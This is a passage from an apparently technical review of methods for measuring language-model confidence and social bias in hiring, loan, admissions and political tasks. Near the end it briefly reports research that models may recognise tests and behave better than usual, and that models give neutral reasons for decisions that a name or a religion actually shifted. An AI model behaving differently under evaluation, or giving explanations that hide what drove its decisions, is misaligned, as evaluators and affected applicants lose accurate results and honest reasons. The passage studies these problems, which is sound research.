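| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 0.69 / 0.15 | 0.69 / 0.23 | 0.71 / 0.22 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 0.79 / 0.04 | 0.73 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.09 |

In all five OpenAI models that returned token probabilities, as in GPT-4.1, those probabilities were better calibrated, but hedging was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Grok 3, the plain stated number was best on both measures. In this test, token probabilities would have given no advantage to someone deciding which of GPT-4.1's answers to check.

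The case for hedging is weaker than the averages suggest, because the ratings may partly reflect the judge's own knowledge. The judge, Maverick, saw the question and the explanation, and it got 79% right when it took the test itself. Qwen3 0.6B got only 25% right, and its stated confidence was barely better than chance (an AUROC of 0.53), yet the judge's ratings of its replies reached an AUROC of 0.76. Tao and colleagues attribute this to small models often ignoring the instructions and the judge rating such replies as uncertain. Maverick may also have noticed mistakes in the explanations. On either account, part of the score is unrelated to how the small model hedged. Hiding the question and the factual content from the judge would show how large that part is.

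The comparison also puts token probabilities at a disadvantage, because averaging over the explanation brings back the dilution problem. On average, about 17% of replies were excluded because a program could not extract an answer or a confidence level. Claude, DeepSeek and OpenAI's reasoning models have no valid token-probability scores, so the averages for the three methods don't cover the same models.

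### Token probabilities against agreement

Tao and colleagues also sampled ten more answers per question from seven Qwen3 models with reasoning off. Using agreement with those samples as the confidence measure gave the lowest ECE at every model size. For the 32B model, ECE was 0.08, against 0.15 for token probabilities, and AUROC was 0.82, against 0.69. This method needs only the models' text output, but it takes about eleven times as much compute as token probabilities.

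Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*. They ran four methods on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with up to 1,000 questions from each of four sets: TriviaQA (trivia), GSM8K (school maths problems), SQuAD (questions about a passage) and BoolQ (yes/no questions). One of the methods, CoCoA, combines both kinds of evidence by multiplying the negative log-probability of an answer by its average disagreement with ten other samples. The cells again give AUROC, then ECE.

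| Method | TriviaQA | GSM8K | SQuAD | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one reply | 0.70 / 0.31 | 0.55 / 0.34 | 0.57 / 0.12 | 0.65 / 0.18 |
| Stated confidence, five replies | 0.69 / 0.23 | 0.74 / 0.15 | 0.75 / 0.11 | 0.64 / 0.17 |
| Agreement among five replies | 0.79 / 0.13 | – | 0.76 / 0.15 | – |
| Sequence probability | 0.84 / 0.15 | 0.84 / 0.10 | 0.84 / 0.12 | 0.67 / 0.20 |
| CoCoA | 0.84 / 0.17 | 0.79 / 0.08 | 0.84 / 0.06 | 0.69 / 0.16 |

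Sequence probability ranked answers better than any text-only method on all four datasets, and it needed only one answer. On the maths problems, the model's stated confidence averaged 99% but it got 65% right, so its stated confidence was nearly useless there. Text-based methods had the lowest ECE on TriviaQA and BoolQ.

The ECE figures for sequence probability and CoCoA need caution because each answer's confidence depends on the other questions in the test set. Hobelsberger and colleagues cut off the most extreme 2% of the uncertainty scores and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1 over the test set. Adding a batch of very hard questions would therefore raise the confidence of all the other answers, even though the model's answers had not changed. This processing has almost no effect on AUROC.

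Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models and, through an API, on DeepSeek-V3. Across their seven metrics, the best overall were two text-only methods, Deg and EigV. Both compare sampled answers in pairs and treat the results as a network. Deg measures how strongly each answer is connected to the others, and EigV estimates how many separate groups of meaning there are. On TriviaQA without reasoning, the AUROCs were:

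| Model | Sequence probability | P(True) | Stated confidence | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

P(True) was the best of these methods for Qwen3 4B but worse than guessing for Llama 3.2 3B. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that self-evaluation depends on the model's ability, but size isn't the whole explanation, since the two models are almost equally large.

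Sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.84 on TriviaQA in one study and 0.60 in the other, both with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Agreement had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.84, respectively. The prompt, the length of the answers or the exact version of the model could explain the difference in sequence probability's results. Sequence probability seems much more sensitive to the set-up than agreement, so a good published result does not guarantee that it will work in a new study.

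The agreement measure Deg improves more than sequence probability when the model reasons before answering. When Ou and colleagues told Qwen3 1.7B to reason first, Deg's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.70 to 0.84, while that of sequence probability rose only from 0.68 to 0.69. On GSM8K with reasoning, Deg reached 0.88, compared with 0.71 for sequence probability and 0.69 for P(True). One would expect this, since a single probability reflects only one reasoning trace.

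Agreement may work less well for stronger models. For DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model in the study, Deg scored only 0.57 on TriviaQA, perhaps because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Ou and colleagues had no token probabilities for it, so they couldn't test whether log-probabilities would have revealed those mistakes.

### The same models at two levels of access

Krasheninnikov, Afolabi and colleagues set out to compare levels of model access directly in *Beyond Grey-Box Assumptions*, a study led by researchers at Amazon. They studied how to choose the 20 examples that would be most useful, once labelled, as worked examples in later prompts. If uncertainty scores are informative, choosing examples that are hard for the model should work better than choosing at random.

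The experiments used seven small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Uncertainty was measured from the probabilities of the possible labels in the version with log-probabilities, and from disagreement among five answers in the text-only version. The best selection method averaged 62.3% accuracy with log-probabilities and 68.7% with text alone.

The log-probability version used base models and the text-only version used their instruction-tuned counterparts, so this result doesn't show that text is better. Random selection, which uses no uncertainty score, already gave 59.8% and 68.2% respectively, so almost the whole gap comes from post-training and the different prompts.

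The gain over random selection is a fairer measure of what the scores contributed. Choosing the most uncertain examples gained 0.2 points with log-probabilities and 0.6 with agreement, both negligible. Cover-ICL, which also selects for variety, gained 2.6 points with log-probabilities and 0.3 with agreement, but more than half of the 2.6 came from a single model, Qwen3 0.6B. The study measures accuracy rather than calibration, and its results give little reason to choose or avoid log-probabilities.

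For short answers without reasoning, log-probabilities are worth using when available because one call can replace five or ten. The researcher should first check on a few hundred graded answers that log-probabilities work for that model and prompt. For answers that follow reasoning, the money is better spent on repeated samples, even when the weights are public.

### How post-training changes calibration

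Pretraining tends to produce calibrated token probabilities, because a model minimises its prediction error by giving each token its true probability of occurring. But when post-training rewards good answers, and B is right 70% of the time on some type of question, the model earns the most reward by always answering B. This pushes the probability of B towards 100%.

In the best-known example, from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the model's ECE on a subset of MMLU rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues had already seen similar overconfidence in models trained on human preferences, and found that adjusting the temperature largely corrected it on several tests. For example, if post-training doubles the log-odds between two answers, a probability of 70% becomes 84%, and dividing the log-odds by 2 restores the 70%. A researcher who has log-probabilities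 for all the options can make this correction after the run, but needs questions with known answers to find the right divisor.

Open-weight families that include both versions allow anyone to repeat the comparison. The results of Tao and colleagues contain six Qwen3 pairs, each consisting of a base model and its post-trained version with reasoning off:

| Model | ECE of token probabilities, base → post-trained | AUROC of token probabilities | ECE of stated confidence |
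|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.58 → 0.57 | 0.71 → 0.66 |
| 1.7B | 0.44 → 0.54 | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| 4B | 0.32 → 0.42 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.40 → 0.37 |
| 8B | 0.31 → 0.36 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.36 → 0.32 |
| 14B | 0.27 → 0.29 | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.34 → 0.27 |
| 30B, mixture of experts | 0.25 → 0.27 | 0.56 → 0.73 | 0.32 → 0.26 |

Post-training made token probabilities more overconfident in the models Tao and colleagues tested, and ECE rose in all six model pairs. They nevertheless write that post-training improved calibration with all three of their methods. Stated confidence, which users see, did become somewhat better calibrated in every pair, and in most pairs token probabilities became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It is therefore too broad to say that post-training harms calibration.

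The Qwen3 figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's, because the Qwen3 figures average over a whole reply, while GPT-4's use the probability of the answer letter. Base models also follow instructions less reliably, so more of their replies may have been unusable, and the results for the two models in a pair may not cover the same questions.

For most closed models, outsiders can't make this comparison because the provider offers only the post-trained version. They can't substitute an open-weight base model, since it also differs in size, architecture and pretraining data. Comparing an older closed model with its successor doesn't isolate the effect of post-training either, because the provider may have changed the pretraining as well. Outsiders can show that such a model is overconfident, but not whether post-training caused this. The same applies to an open-weight model whose developer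 keeps the base version private.

### How response bias distorts measured uncertainty

Even exact probabilities can give the wrong confidence if the model favours a position or a label. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever of two answers comes first, regardless of their content. The entropy is 0.33 nats in either order, which looks like fairly high confidence, and averaging the two entropies doesn't reveal the problem. Averaging each answer's probabilities across the two orders first gives 0.5 and 0.5, and an entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options.

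Liu, Wang and He (2025), in *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, tested this approach on 2,000 questions about images, 1,000 each from the VL-Checklist and CREPE datasets. Each question offered two correct and two incorrect descriptions, and the model had to pick a correct one. For GPT-4o, they read the option probabilities from the top 20 tokens that OpenAI returned at the time. They averaged these probabilities over ten prompts that differed in wording, option order or option labels, and used the entropy to predict whether the model's answer was wrong.

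| Method for GPT-4o | Calls | AUROC on VL-Checklist | AUROC on CREPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one prompt | 1 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Entropy, same prompt repeated | 10 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Entropy, reworded prompts | 10 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Entropy, reordered options | 10 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Entropy, new labels | 10 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Sum of the last three entropies | 30 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Number of different answers, same prompt repeated | 10 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
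| Number of different answers, reworded prompts | 10 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Repeating the same prompt hardly helped, so the improvement came from varying the prompt rather than from extra calls. Resizing or rotating the images, or adding noise to them, helped less than changing the text.

Because two of the four descriptions were correct, part of the entropy came from having two good answers rather than from missing knowledge. Liu and colleagues therefore used the answer key to split the total:

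$$H = H_{\text{epistemic}} + P(\text{correct}) \times H_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The epistemic part is calculated by counting the two correct descriptions as one answer, and the aleatoric part measures the spread between them. If the correct descriptions have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and the incorrect ones 0.15 and 0.05, the total entropy is 1.14 nats, of which 0.61 is epistemic. The remaining 0.53 is the aleatoric entropy of 0.66 multiplied by 0.8, the combined probability of the correct descriptions.

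With GPT-4o, a single prompt understated epistemic uncertainty most on the questions where the model was least confident, and option order had the strongest effect. Qwen2-VL, an open-weight model, showed the same pattern for option order but not clearly for labels. Some understatement is built into the method, because the entropy of averaged probabilities can never be lower than the average of the separate entropies. The method does not guarantee higher AUROCs, so they are better evidence that single prompts distort the ranking. The distortion is also greatest on the questions the model is likely to get wrong, where a confidence score matters most.

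The methods in the last two rows of the table need only text, so they also work with closed models that don't provide probabilities. Counting the different answers to ten reworded prompts did about as well as using the probability of GPT-4o's answer to a single prompt, which had an AUROC of 0.73 on VL-Checklist and 0.58 on CREPE. A researcher who planned to sample the same prompt ten times can instead reword the question or shuffle the options between runs without making more calls.

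## Measuring social bias from answers and decisions

Having only a model's text is less limiting when measuring social bias than when measuring confidence, because the harm usually comes from what the model answers or decides. Choosing the task is the harder problem, because the same model can appear fair on a questionnaire but biased when it screens job applications. Two tasks can even show bias in opposite directions.

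### Questions with and without enough evidence

*BBQ* (Alicia Parrish and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Bias Benchmark for QA, a widely used question set. In one item, an old man is talking to a much younger man in the park, and the question is who has trouble remembering things. The options are the old man, the young man and "unknown". The ambiguous version gives no more information, so only "unknown" is correct. The disambiguated version adds that the old man was helping the younger man remember details of a party, so the younger man is correct. Each version is also paired with an opposite question, which in this item is who has a good memory. The full set has 58,492 items.

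An answer follows the stereotype if it picks the old man for the first question or the young man for the second. *PakBBQ* (2025), one of several national adaptations, gives the scoring formulas. If $n$ answers name a person and $n_s$ of those follow the stereotype, then

$$s_{\text{disambiguated}} = 2\,\frac{n_s}{n} - 1, \qquad s_{\text{ambiguous}} = (1 - \text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_s}{n} - 1\right)$$

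Both scores run from −1 to 1. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 ambiguous questions, follows the stereotype in 15 and contradicts it in 5. Its accuracy is 0.80 and its bias score is 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10. The ambiguous score equals the share of answers that follow the stereotype minus the share that contradict it. A model that never answers "unknown", follows the stereotype in 55 questions and contradicts it in 45 would also score 0.10, but with an accuracy of zero, so a study needs to report both accuracy and the bias score.

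Accuracy is harder to interpret in disambiguated contexts, because a model can answer wrongly through poor reading as well as bias. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), a Filipino version, points out that a model can get these questions wrong without favouring the stereotype, whereas *BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian version, treats low accuracy in either context as a sign of bias. *BharatBBQ* also adds a useful score that separates stereotyping from a habit of picking the same group whatever the question. On the original measure, a model that named the old man for both questions would score zero, because one answer follows the stereotype and the other contradicts it.

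### Indirect cues in ImplicitBBQ

Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) replaced the group labels with characteristics in *ImplicitBBQ*. The old man becomes Person A, who has wrinkles, and the young man becomes Person B, who has smooth skin. They kept the 60 of 140 candidate cues that human annotators consistently linked to the intended group. No cue for race passed this test, so the set covers age, gender, region, religion, caste and socioeconomic status.

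They tested eight open-weight and three closed models. The table gives results for ambiguous questions, first with explicit labels and then with implicit cues.

| Model | Accuracy, explicit → implicit | Bias score, explicit → implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open-weight models | 0.87 → 0.27 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.98 → 0.68 | 0.02 → 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.97 → 0.76 | 0.06 → 0.03 |
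| GPT-5-mini | 0.89 → 0.42 | 0.12 → 0.09 |

In the open-weight models, implicit bias was about six times as high as explicit bias, almost entirely because the models answered "unknown" less often when given implicit cues. With explicit labels, they named a person in about 13% of ambiguous questions, and roughly 70% of those answers followed the stereotype. With implicit cues, they named a person in 73%, and roughly 71% of those answers followed the stereotype.

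Accuracy stayed at 0.93 or higher with harmless cues, such as owning a blue pen, so the new format alone doesn't explain the drop. But the study didn't test explicit labels, such as "Person A is old", in the new format. Developers may have trained their models to answer "unknown" to questions worded like those in BBQ, which has been public since 2021. If so, unfamiliar wording rather than indirect cues could explain part of the gap.

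Caste had the highest implicit score in the open-weight models, at 0.60. Adding safety instructions and five worked examples to the prompt cut the average across all dimensions from 0.31 to 0.06, but the caste score was still 0.23.

The closed models answered only 600 questions because of the cost, while each condition for the open-weight models had about 8,000. If the 600 divide evenly between explicit and implicit cues and between ambiguous and disambiguated contexts, each closed-model figure in the table is based on about 150 answers. The 95% interval for GPT-5-mini's implicit bias score would then be about −0.03 to 0.21. This is precise enough to show that the closed models scored below the open-weight average, but not to rank the three closed models. Gemini's explicit bias score of 0.06 is also puzzling, because a model that named a person in only 3% of answers can't score that high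 unless the two averages weight the questions differently. Running the open-weight models on the same 600 questions would make the comparison cleaner.

Vedula and colleagues report a temperature of 0.1 for all experiments, but this setting almost certainly had no effect on GPT-5-mini. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* lists GPT-5-mini among the models that return an error when a request sets a temperature. According to the error message a developer quotes in the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, only the default value of 1 works. Vedula and colleagues reached the model through OpenRouter, where providers ignore unsupported settings by default, according to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*. Their requests would therefore have run at temperature 1 without a warning.

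If a model without reasoning had a 60% chance of answering "unknown" rather than naming a person at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.1 would raise that chance to about 98%. GPT-5-mini reasons before it answers, so the effect on its results is harder to predict, but the gap between its accuracy of 0.42 and Haiku's 0.68 may reflect different settings as well as different models. OpenRouter's "require_parameters" option restricts a request to providers that support all of its settings.

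### Counterfactual pairs and their arithmetic

Researchers use counterfactual pairs to measure how a model treats people, rather than what it assumes about them, which question sets measure. They make two copies of a CV or loan application that differ only in a cue to the applicant's group, send each copy in a separate request and compare the decisions. If both copies go in the same request, researchers also have to repeat the comparison with the order swapped.

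Names are the usual cue, but they are imprecise. Vedula and colleagues note that a name can suggest religion, region and ethnicity as well as gender, and that people don't always read it as the researcher intended. Using many names for each group reduces the risk that a result depends on a single name.

Suppose a study of 500 pairs gives these results:

| | Applicant from group B approved | Applicant from group B rejected |
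|---|---|---|
| **Applicant from group A approved** | 190 | 60 |
| **Applicant from group A rejected** | 40 | 210 |

The model approves 50% of group A and 46% of group B, a gap of 4 points. McNemar's test uses only the pairs with different decisions, because the others don't favour either group:

$$z = \frac{60 - 40}{\sqrt{60 + 40}} = 2.0$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The exact version of the test gives 0.057, so the evidence is borderline. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points. Comparing 50% with 46% as if they came from unrelated applications would give a z of only 1.3, so the analysis should keep the pairs together.

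In the 100 split decisions, only the imbalance between 60 and 40 points to a preference, because even two identical copies would sometimes get different decisions. A model might also be biased when the average gap is zero, for example if it favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs. Sending identical copies gives the normal rate of disagreement, and a higher rate when the copies differ in the group cue would reveal effects that cancel out in the average.

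### When every decision looks the same

Now suppose a model approves one application with probability 0.97 when the name suggests group A and 0.99 when it suggests group B. The most likely answer is "approve" both times, so greedy decoding shows no difference. Yet the model would reject the first applicant three times as often as the second. The difference in log-odds is

$$\log\frac{0.99}{0.01} - \log\frac{0.97}{0.03} = 4.60 - 3.48 = 1.12$$

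A researcher with log-probabilities could read this from two calls if the model answers without reasoning. With text alone, the number of runs needed for each version, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level, is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.97 \times 0.03 + 0.99 \times 0.01)}{(0.99 - 0.97)^2} \approx 765$$

Even 765 runs might not help on Gemini 3.6 Flash, because its fixed top-p could remove "reject" before sampling.

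In practice, researchers spread the runs over many applications, which also makes the result more general. They can get more information from each run by choosing borderline applications. A preference that shifts the log-odds by 0.2 raises an approval rate of 50% by 5 points, but raises a rate of 95% by less than 1 point.

### Hiring, loans and admissions

The same arithmetic may help explain the main result of Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave closed and open-weight models job applications that differed in cues to race and gender, and told the models not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in a simple set-up, but gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points when the prompt included details such as a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.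 Any gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks conclude that realistic details make fair models biased. The instruction to be selective may instead have moved more candidates towards the borderline, exposing an existing preference. Reporting approval rates and log-odds along with the gaps would help distinguish the two explanations.

Karvonen and Marks also removed names from applications and added membership of a college's alumni network. Interview rates still differed between candidates linked to historically Black colleges, such as Howard and Morehouse, and those linked to mostly White ones, such as Georgetown and Emory. Deleting names therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment, though a college can also suggest prestige or location. The researchers reduced the gaps by editing the internal states of open-weight models.

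*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such effects using only the text output of the model under study. One language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes attributes that might affect decisions. The system then writes a pair of application versions for each attribute, collects the studied model's decisions and applies McNemar's test, with a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of attributes tested.

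They applied it to seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. Most of the reported effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favoured minorities. The search also found effects that a standard list of groups would miss. For example, two Gemma models favoured formally written loan applications.

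The automated edits are the weak point, since a rewrite meant to change one attribute may change others. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for this reason, but its ratings were within one point of people's 80% of the time, so some flawed pairs probably remained. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair. A bank may have good reason to consider some of the attributes, so each finding needs a separate judgement of whether the effect is discriminatory.

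### Word associations and dialect

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025, adapted a psychological test of associations. The prompt gives a list of words and asks the model to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. If $N(s, X)$ is the number of words from list $X$ that the model pairs with name $s$, the score is

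$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(s_a, X_a)}{N(s_a, X_a) + N(s_a, X_b)} + \frac{N(s_b, X_b)}{N(s_b, X_a) + N(s_b, X_b)} - 1$$

Here $X_a$ contains the words that the stereotype links to $s_a$, and $X_b$ contains those it links to $s_b$. A score of 1 means the model assigned every word according to the stereotype. In one reply, GPT-4 assigned "boy" to five of seven science subjects and "girl" to five of seven arts subjects, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

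Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found a significant association for 19. GPT-4 was among the models with strong associations, although it had correctly chosen "not enough info" on 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. The researchers then asked the models to make related decisions. In one task, the model wrote profiles of a White and a Black job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. GPT-4 tended to recommend the White candidate as the executive.

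This is the opposite of what Karvonen and Marks found in hiring, but the two studies used different models and different tasks. Bai and colleagues had the model assign two roles to two people, while Karvonen and Marks asked for a yes or no about each candidate. Developers' training against discrimination may carry over more to the familiar yes/no task than to assigning roles. Anyone who claims that a model "favours" a group should therefore name the task.

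A further weakness of the association score is that a weak model that assigns words haphazardly will score near zero without being fair. Larger models scored higher in the work by Bai and colleagues and in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which used medical topics and found averages of 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.22 for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. The medical study suggests that more capable models learn deeper stereotypes. But they may just sort more consistently, because two names and two obvious groups of words look like a puzzle with an intended solution.

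Models can also show racial bias in response to dialect. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models texts in African American English and Standard American English without mentioning race. They measured how likely the models were to describe the writer with particular adjectives, and found strongly negative associations with African American English. The models also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, convicted them and sentenced them to death more often.

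The adjective measure needs the probability of each adjective after each text. OpenAI's API already restricted access to these probabilities for GPT-4, so Hofmann and colleagues had to modify the method for that model. With current closed models, researchers can still sample the job or the verdict and analyse the decisions as counterfactual pairs. The two texts in each pair should have the same meaning. Otherwise, a difference in content could cause the gap between the decisions.

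### Paired political requests

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias that need only a model's text replies. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request might ask for an argument for the Democratic position on health care, and the other for the Republican position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful, acknowledged opposing views or were refusals. It rated 94% of its own pairs as even-handed, compared with 89% of GPT-5's and 66% of those from the open-weight Llama 4.

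OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in tone. Its grader checked answers for faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully or escalating the user's language. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed political bias. Because that figure includes replies on non-political subjects, it gives little indication of how often political answers are biased.

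Unlike two copies of a CV, the two requests in each pair call for different content. If the evidence on a question favours one side, two accurate replies should not be mirror images. The grader can also share the political leaning of the model it grades, especially when they are the same model. Having people with different political views rate a sample of pairs would show how much this affects the grades.

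### Tests that compare sentence probabilities

Two older benchmarks can't be run on most current closed models because they need the probabilities a model assigns to given text. CrowS-Pairs (2020) contains pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention, one of them more stereotyped. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability, and 50% means no overall preference. StereoSet (2021) compares stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated completions of a text, with the unrelated one included to test whether the model prefers sensible text at all.

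Both need probabilities for text that the researcher supplies. Asking a closed model which sentence is more likely is not a substitute for these probabilities, as Hu and Levy's work on grammar showed.

| Design | What the researcher compares | Token probabilities needed? |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, ImplicitBBQ | Answers that follow or contradict a stereotype | No |
| Counterfactual pairs | Decisions about otherwise identical people | No, but they help with near-certain decisions |
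| Word association | Words the model assigns to each group | No |
| Dialect prompts | Adjectives, jobs or verdicts | Only for the adjectives |
| Paired political requests | Replies to opposite sides | No |
| CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet | Probabilities of fixed texts | Yes |

Leaving closed models out of these two benchmarks is a small loss. Blodgett and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, found that many of the benchmarks' sentence pairs didn't make clear which stereotype they tested, or differed in more than the group mentioned. A model's preference for one sentence may also reflect how common its words are. The benchmarks are still useful for comparing a base model with its post-trained version, since both are tested on the same flawed sentences.

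### Refusals, forced choices and recognised tests

Refusals can hide bias. In the decision task of Bai and colleagues, about 20% of tests ended in a refusal. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 such tests, and 60% of its answers put the minority candidate at a disadvantage. The rate across all 100 tests could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, depending on how the model would have answered the other 20. Refusing can also be a form of unequal treatment. If a model declines to write a reference for 10% of applicants with Muslim names and 2% of those with Christian names, excluding refusals from the analysis hides that difference. Researchers should compare refusal rates between groups as well as decisions.

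Tests that force a model to choose an answer are weak evidence of the opinions users will encounter in ordinary conversation. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) examined studies that make models agree or disagree with statements from a political questionnaire. Models gave substantially different answers when they weren't forced to choose, and their answers also changed with paraphrasing and with the wording used to force a choice.

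This objection is strong for questionnaires and word lists but weak for hiring tests, because software that screens applicants does require a yes or no, so a forced choice reflects actual use. Researchers should match the response format to how the model would be used, and allow free-form answers where users write freely.

The hardest objection to answer is that models may recognise a test and behave better than usual. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models of the time could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though less well than people. That doesn't show that models are less biased when they recognise a test. Karvonen and Marks found that bias appeared when the prompts became more realistic, which fits test recognition but also fits the explanation based on borderline candidates.

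Researchers can reduce the risk by using new documents from the setting they want to study and avoiding well-known wording. They can then compare the results with those from a standard benchmark. If a model looks fair only on the benchmark, the results from the realistic documents are the better guide to how it will behave, whatever the reason for the difference.

### Biases the reasoning does not mention

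Comparing a model's decisions can reveal bias that its explanations don't show. Karvonen and Marks found that models justified biased outcomes with neutral reasons. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured bias separately in the reasoning steps and the answers of five models and found a correlation below 0.6 between the two in most cases.

Arcuschin and colleagues focus on "unverbalized biases", which they define as attributes that shift a model's decisions but that the model cites as a reason in no more than 30% of the input pairs where the decision changed. Mentioning an attribute without using it as a reason doesn't count. In one example, over 2,500 inputs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions.

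The 30% threshold is too generous to be convincing on its own, because many decisions change by chance. The published gap and p-value imply that about 355 of the 2,500 loan decisions changed, roughly 224 in favour of the minority religion and 131 against it. The excess is about 93, or 26% of the changes. A model that cited religion in only those 93 cases would be giving honest reasons but would still fall below the threshold. This objection does not overturn the Claude result. Claude cited religion in about 44 cases, so even if all were among the 93, around half of the excess would remain unexplained.

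Running each version several times would help identify the applications where religion reliably changes the decision. The researcher could then check the reasoning only in those cases.

A model that mentions applicants' attributes more often isn't necessarily less biased. Grok 4.1 Fast commented on applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models, sometimes to dismiss them as irrelevant. The system therefore removed many attributes from its list of unmentioned biases, although some of them still affected Grok's decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic check sometimes mistakes a mention of an attribute for a reason behind the decision. On 100 samples, its results matched human judgements 84% of the time.

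This kind of study is harder to interpret on the newest closed models because the provider hides the reasoning trace or shows only a summary. A researcher who finds no mention of religion can't tell whether the model never wrote it or the summary omitted it. The researcher can still measure the gap in decisions, but needs an open-weight model to compare it with the full trace.

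## Examining social bias inside an open-weight model

A model that approves applicants with Black and White names equally often may not represent race internally. It may also represent race without using it, or use it in ways that cancel out over this set of applications. The decisions alone can't distinguish these cases, and the difference matters once someone rewords the prompt or fine-tunes the model. With access to the weights, a researcher can look for a representation of race in the model's internal states, alter it and see whether the decisions change.

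### From a readable attribute to a causal test

1. **Save internal states** for counterfactual pairs of prompts, at every layer.
2. **Train a probe** to tell the groups apart, and test it on names it hasn't seen. Otherwise it may only have memorised the names.
3. **Find the direction.** The simplest way is to subtract one group's average state from the other's and scale the result to length 1. For any state $h$, the projection $h \cdot u$ onto this direction $u$ is a single number that shows how far the state leans towards one group.
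4. **Change the projection** and let the rest of the network run.
5. **Compare the decisions** with those of the unedited model, and with those after an equally large edit in a random direction.

An accurate probe is little evidence about bias. The applicant's name is in the prompt, and the model would need it to write the applicant a letter, so a capable model should encode the name and much of what it implies. The causal claim has to rest on the edit in step 4, and different edits support different claims.

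| Edit | New projection | What a changed decision suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Zero | The decision depended on the attribute, or the edit damaged the model |
| Midpoint edit | Halfway between the two groups' averages | The same, with less risk of damage |
| Swap | The value from another applicant | The model treats this part of the state much like the name itself |
| Steering | The old value plus a chosen amount | The decision can respond to this direction, at that strength |

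Suppose the average projection is 12 for one group and 8 for the other. Removal sets every projection to 0, a value that never occurs in normal use, while the midpoint edit sets them all to 10. Either edit can show that a model uses an attribute, whereas steering with large amounts shows only that the model could use it.

### The hiring study of Karvonen and Marks

Karvonen and Marks asked each model to screen job candidates. Each prompt included one of 111 real IT résumés, with the name changed, and one of four instructions not to discriminate. They tested three closed models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open-weight models (Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B, Gemma-3 27B and Mistral Small 24B).

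Adding Meta's name, office locations and a description of its culture to this simple prompt raised Mistral's gap in interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. The same addition produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in the closed models. When the closed models had to reason briefly before answering, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10%. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, so they don't explain the preference.

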